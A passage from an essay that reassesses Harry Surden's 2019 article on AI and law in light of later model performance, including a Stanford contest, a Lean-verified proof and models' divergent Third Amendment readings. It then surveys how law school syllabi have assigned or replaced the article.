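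The contest was less demanding than its headline result suggests. Professors were asked to spend at most about three minutes on each answer and do no research. The AI answers were similarly short, with a target of about 90 words. A win means only that an answer beat one a professor wrote in a hurry, so the AI and the professors could both do worse on policy questions than on recall questions without changing the win percentage. The 16 professors were volunteers from a pool of 60.

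AI has done less well on longer work. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested language models on the exam for members of Poland's appeal chamber for public procurement, which includes writing a judgment. They report weak logical argument, invented material and wrong citations. Salinas and colleagues found that newer models, led by Claude Opus 4.7, also beat the professors on average, but another AI model judged that comparison, after the researchers had checked that its choices matched the professors' majority view.

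### Abstract problems with definite answers

In the 2019 article, Surden lists abstraction and open-endedness together as things AI handles badly. Mathematics is extremely abstract but not open-ended, since a proof is either valid or not.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The problem's abstraction was not itself a barrier. But the proof is not evidence against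 Surden's first criterion, because the task had a definite answer and a computer could reject every wrong step.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Law includes both kinds. Software can check whether a cited case exists or compare a tax program's output with a correct return, but it can't certify that a settlement offer is wise or that a jury will find an argument moving. The Stanford result suggests that expert agreement can partly replace an automated checker, at least for short answers, but getting it is slower and more expensive than running Lean.

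### The governor and the Third Amendment

The Third Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. For his keynote, Surden asked GPT-4 whether the amendment would let the governor of Colorado stay in his house. GPT-4 read "soldier" literally and answered that the governor had no right to stay, but not because of the Third Amendment. Claude, given the same question, answered just as confidently that the amendment covers all government officials. The homeowner can keep the governor out under either answer, but the two readings would produce opposite judgments in a lawsuit that rested on the amendment alone.

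Surden argues that neither reading is simply right. Judges are supposed to choose between them openly, in light of precedent and policy, but each model gave one reading without making clear that there was a choice. A judge who consulted only one model might adopt its reading without noticing the alternative. Including the word "originalism" (the view that the Constitution keeps its original meaning) in the question can also push a model toward an originalist answer.

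Surden is sure that some judges already put such questions to chatbots, openly or in secret. Avery (2026) recounts that Lord Justice Birss, a British appeal judge, said publicly in 2023 that he had used generative AI to help draft opinions. As with risk scores, the danger is that judges will defer to the output, but a page of fluent legal reasoning is harder to recognize as an estimate than a score is, because it looks like what judges write themselves.

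When Surden warned about value choices in 2019, he expected AI to handle them badly enough for people to notice. The example shows that models now handle them smoothly, so the remaining objection is that a judge, not software, has the authority to make them.

In the interview with CU Boulder, Surden considers the leading models reasonably accurate on basic legal scenarios but weaker on nuanced ones that call for an attorney's intuition and experience. He treats a ChatGPT answer as likely to be reliable about 90% of the time and often checks it against one or two other models. Suppose that three models are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and that their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

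0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or about 97%. If the models have all learned the same mistake, checking adds nothing and the figure stays at 90%. On the Third Amendment, where Surden sees no single right answer, a second model can reveal that there is a choice but cannot make it.

The outline of a talk by Surden on reliability lists three strategies: checking with several models, using harnesses (software that controls what a model receives and does), and using test suites (sets of problems for measuring a model's performance). Test suites work best where people agree on the answers, so they are most useful for the same tasks that he thought suited AI in 2019.

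### Did the article understate AI?

A critic can say that, only a few years before software began to do parts of lawyers' most valuable work, the article told them that work was safe. A defender can reply that Surden described the AI of 2019 and expressly declined to forecast. The critic is right about some of the article's sentences and the defender about others.

Most of the article's technical description was accurate for its time. Surden repeatedly refers to "today's AI", and he was right that the systems of 2019 could not draft a merger agreement or handle simple common-sense questions. His keynote shows that leading models still failed at such tasks in early 2022. His sentence on Strong AI was also accurate for its time, since it reports how much evidence there was then.

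Surden doubted that persuasive essays contained patterns for AI to find. That was a claim about human writing rather than the software of 2019, and it was mistaken, because the patterns were already in the texts.

Surden's statement that advocacy, problem-solving and policy analysis are "unlikely to be subject to automation" partly describes the technology of the time and partly predicts the future. He ties it to the limits of current technology, but "unlikely" refers to the future, and elsewhere he says that his criteria help explain AI's "near future" impact on law. A student choosing a career in 2019 would reasonably have read the statement as a forecast. Read that way, it was too confident about drafting arguments and analyzing policy questions. The studies discussed here did not test client counseling or long-term strategy, so they give no reason yet to reject that part of his list.

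## The article as a teaching text

Law students were assigned Surden's article within eight months of its publication. *Artificial Intelligence, Technology, and the Law* (Stein, 2020), the syllabus for a seminar at the University of Florida, makes it required reading for the first class on January 14, 2020. The syllabus specifies "Part I ONLY", which covers Surden's explanation of how AI works but not his survey of legal uses.

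Stein may have assigned only part of the article because she planned about 60 pages of reading a week, and the whole article would have taken up more than half of that. She also assigned 34 pages of *Playing with the Data* (2017), in which David Lehr and Paul Ohm explain machine learning to legal scholars in more detail than Surden does. The next three classes covered transparency, discrimination, and then risk scores and predictive policing, so she had less need for Surden's short treatment of them. For the opening class, each student wrote 700 to 900 words on what they still wanted to know about AI and which legal, policy or ethical issues seemed most important. Stein's fall 2020 syllabus keeps the same part of the article and adds videos, including a 12-minute introduction to machine learning.

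Ching-Fu Lin used much more of the article at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan. *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy* (Lin, 2020) requires all but the first page for a class on March 13, 2020. It was the longest reading that week, at 32 of the 102 required pages. The other texts covered regulation and the difficulty of seeing how machine-learning systems reach their results. Surden's survey of legal uses was part of the general background Lin gave students before they turned to self-driving cars, medicine and criminal justice.

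### Law school courses around 2020

Johnson and Shen's *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) indicates roughly how many US courses might have had a use for such an article. They searched the catalogs of 197 law schools for courses offered since spring 2016 that devoted at least a third of their time to law and AI. They found 115 courses at 51 of the schools (26%). The 30 highest-ranked schools offered 68 of the courses, and the 100 lowest-ranked offered 12.

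The true number was probably higher. Some catalogs were out of date or behind a password, and a search for words such as "robot" would miss an evidence course that spent several weeks on faked video.

Sixty of the courses were overviews, where a general introduction is most useful. Few courses assigned a textbook. Johnson and Shen suspect this was less because suitable books were scarce than because professors preferred to assemble their own reading lists. A self-contained article fits easily into such a list.

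Shen had taught an AI seminar at the University of Minnesota, and his part of the study is a guide for other teachers. He recommends short practice guides, treatises, "high-level overviews" and specialized articles. Surden's article is the only overview he cites.

Johnson and Shen's database records texts named in course listings, but their study gives no count of how often any particular article was assigned. The Florida and Tsing Hua syllabi show that some teachers used Surden's article, but not how common this was. Public syllabi are an uneven sample because many schools keep theirs private. Three of the six US courses discussed in this section are at the University of Florida, whose law school posts its syllabi online.

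Citations don't reliably show how many courses have taught the article. Johnson and Shen also cite Surden in their first footnote, but only for his remark that people have written a lot about AI and law recently.

### Why it suits a first class

Law professors usually have no training in AI, and Shen says preparing his first seminar on it took him many hours of reading, watching, and talking to people. Surden's article can save a teacher some of that work.

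Surden's article is free to read, and Stein's syllabus links to a copy on SSRN, an online archive of research papers. But according to the University of Colorado's record of the article, copying beyond fair use and educational use requires permission, so linking to it is simpler than reprinting it.

The article uses familiar examples to explain each method, a spam filter for machine learning and a tax rule for rules-based AI, and it uses no mathematics. Stein and Johnson both tell students that they need no scientific background for a course on AI and law. Surden explains the technology first, then its uses, then the concerns it raises, so a teacher can stop after the first part without leaving students in the middle of an argument.

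Johnson, who took Shen's seminar as a student, thinks another obstacle to enrollment is that students may see the subject as impractical and close to science fiction. Surden's focus on existing systems is a good answer to that, but it also limits the article's use in teaching. Shen spent some weeks on tools for legal practice and others on speculative questions, such as what would happen if robots became sentient, for which he showed the films *Her* and *Ex Machina*. Surden deliberately left such questions out, so a teacher who wants to discuss them needs other readings.

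### What a teacher has to add

The article's most obvious gap is large language models. Stein's fall 2021 syllabus still requires Part I but adds a *Nature* article by Matthew Hutson on the rise and risks of AI that generates language. Her students read it about 15 months before the release of ChatGPT. By fall 2023, Stein was spending a whole class on generative AI, its reliability, and transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

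The article also doesn't teach students how to judge whether software sorts documents well, though it explains that software sorts them by the words in them. Judging this takes at least two figures, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the software finds, and precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant. In the comparison that Cormack and Grossman reanalyzed, for example, Relativity aiR did much better on recall than on precision. Most of the documents it selected were irrelevant and someone still had to weed them out, which a lawyer who asked only about recall would not know.

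Surden's one-line tax rule could make a good class exercise, with students applying the code literally and finding the mistake for themselves.

The article's sources are weaker than its explanations. Many of Surden's footnotes cite Forbes, Medium and similar websites. This matters little for his account of basic methods, which any machine learning textbook will confirm. It matters more for his claims about how widely people use a tool or what AI cannot do, because a student checking them needs the underlying evidence, which a popular article may only summarize. Stein assigned a Forbes article on AI trends herself, but she also assigned the more rigorous excerpt from Lehr and Ohm. In 2021 she also had a computer scientist, Vincent Bindschaedler, visit the first class. Shen considers guest speakers a key to his seminar's success.

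Surden's claims about the limits of AI also need updating, and students could do some of that themselves. Lin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law & Policy*, asks students for pairs of reaction papers, one written with a tool such as ChatGPT and the other entirely by the student. A teacher could adapt this to the 2019 article by having students choose a task that Surden thought unsuitable for AI, try it with and without a chatbot, and compare the results. The exercise would also show them how much the assessment of AI's ability depends on who judges the work.

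### What newer courses assign

Between 2020 and 2024, Lin moved the article from required to optional reading on his syllabus, along with two other general introductions to AI: a 2016 Stanford-led report on AI and life in 2030 and the AI Now Institute's 2019 report. He kept several older texts as required reading, including a 2009 article on regulating new technologies and a 2016 article on opacity in machine learning. He gives no reasons, but the pattern suggests that general surveys of AI stopped being required reading sooner than texts on a lasting problem, whatever their age.

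It is unclear whether Stein still uses the article, because the syllabuses for fall 2022, 2023, and fall 2025 refer students to Canvas, a course website, for their readings. The opening class in fall 2025 has the same title as in 2020, "Introduction to Algorithms, Machine Learning, and Artificial Intelligence".

Two other courses start with *A Jargon-free Explanation of How AI Large Language Models Work*, a 2023 article by Timothy B. Lee and Sean Trott on the technology site Ars Technica. Bambauer and Villasenor (2024), in *AI, Technology, and the Law*, ask students at Florida to skim it for the first class. At George Mason University, Ferraro and Jaffer (2026), in *The Emerging Law of Artificial Intelligence*, combine it with 10 pages of a policy guide and 6 pages of technical background from the US Copyright Office. With 17 pages of Lee and Trott, the reading on the technology totals 33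 pages, the same length as Surden's article. Neither course lists anything by Surden. Both introduce the technology with a plain-language explanation, as Stein did in 2020, but the explanation is now mainly about language models.

An older text can still be useful for teaching. Levine and Todd's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a fall syllabus from the University of Houston, introduces the subject with chapters from Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, a book from the early 1990s, along with a guide to types of machine learning and two short videos. Levine and Todd call the book "excellent, although older" and point out that AI as a technical field is much older than ChatGPT. OpenCasebook's *Introduction to AI*, a unit in a free online casebook that cites work from as late as October 2024, requires Lehr and Ohm's 2017 article but not Surden's. Lehr and Ohm's article may have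 lasted better because it describes how people build a machine-learning system, which has changed less than what such systems can do.

Other teachers go well beyond a plain-language introduction. Nguyen's Florida syllabus, *AI Foundations & Legal Practice*, cites articles from October 2025 and uses Simon Prince's textbook *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023), which is free to download. Students must be able to read and write basic Python code, and they do regular homework. The course begins with the same division into expert systems and machine learning that Surden uses. It then spends several weeks on neural networks, from the earliest artificial neurons to the transformer, before showing students how to use language models for tasks such as searching and summarizing documents.

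The seventh week of Nguyen's course is a good argument for this much technical detail. Students use what they have learned about training to examine developers' value choices, such as how to label data and balance precision against recall, and how those choices can lead to discrimination. Surden warns that biased data can produce biased predictions. A student who has trained a model can also look for bias that enters through the design. However, the Python prerequisite will put some students off. For the many lawyers who need to understand AI but will never build it, an article like Surden's is a more realistic place to start.

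At the University of Virginia, law professor Nachbar and computer scientist Evans teach a joint course that opens with an introduction to language models and puts law and computer science students on the same project teams. The computer science students are expected to explain their field to the law students, who, unlike readers of an article, can ask about whatever they don't follow.

Surden's newer overviews would be natural replacements. His 2024 essay and his keynote explain language models to the same audience, but neither is among the introductory readings that these courses list publicly. A teacher who likes the 2019 article could assign Part I together with the essay. Students would then get the article's spam filter and tax rule examples, along with an explanation of the language models they already use.
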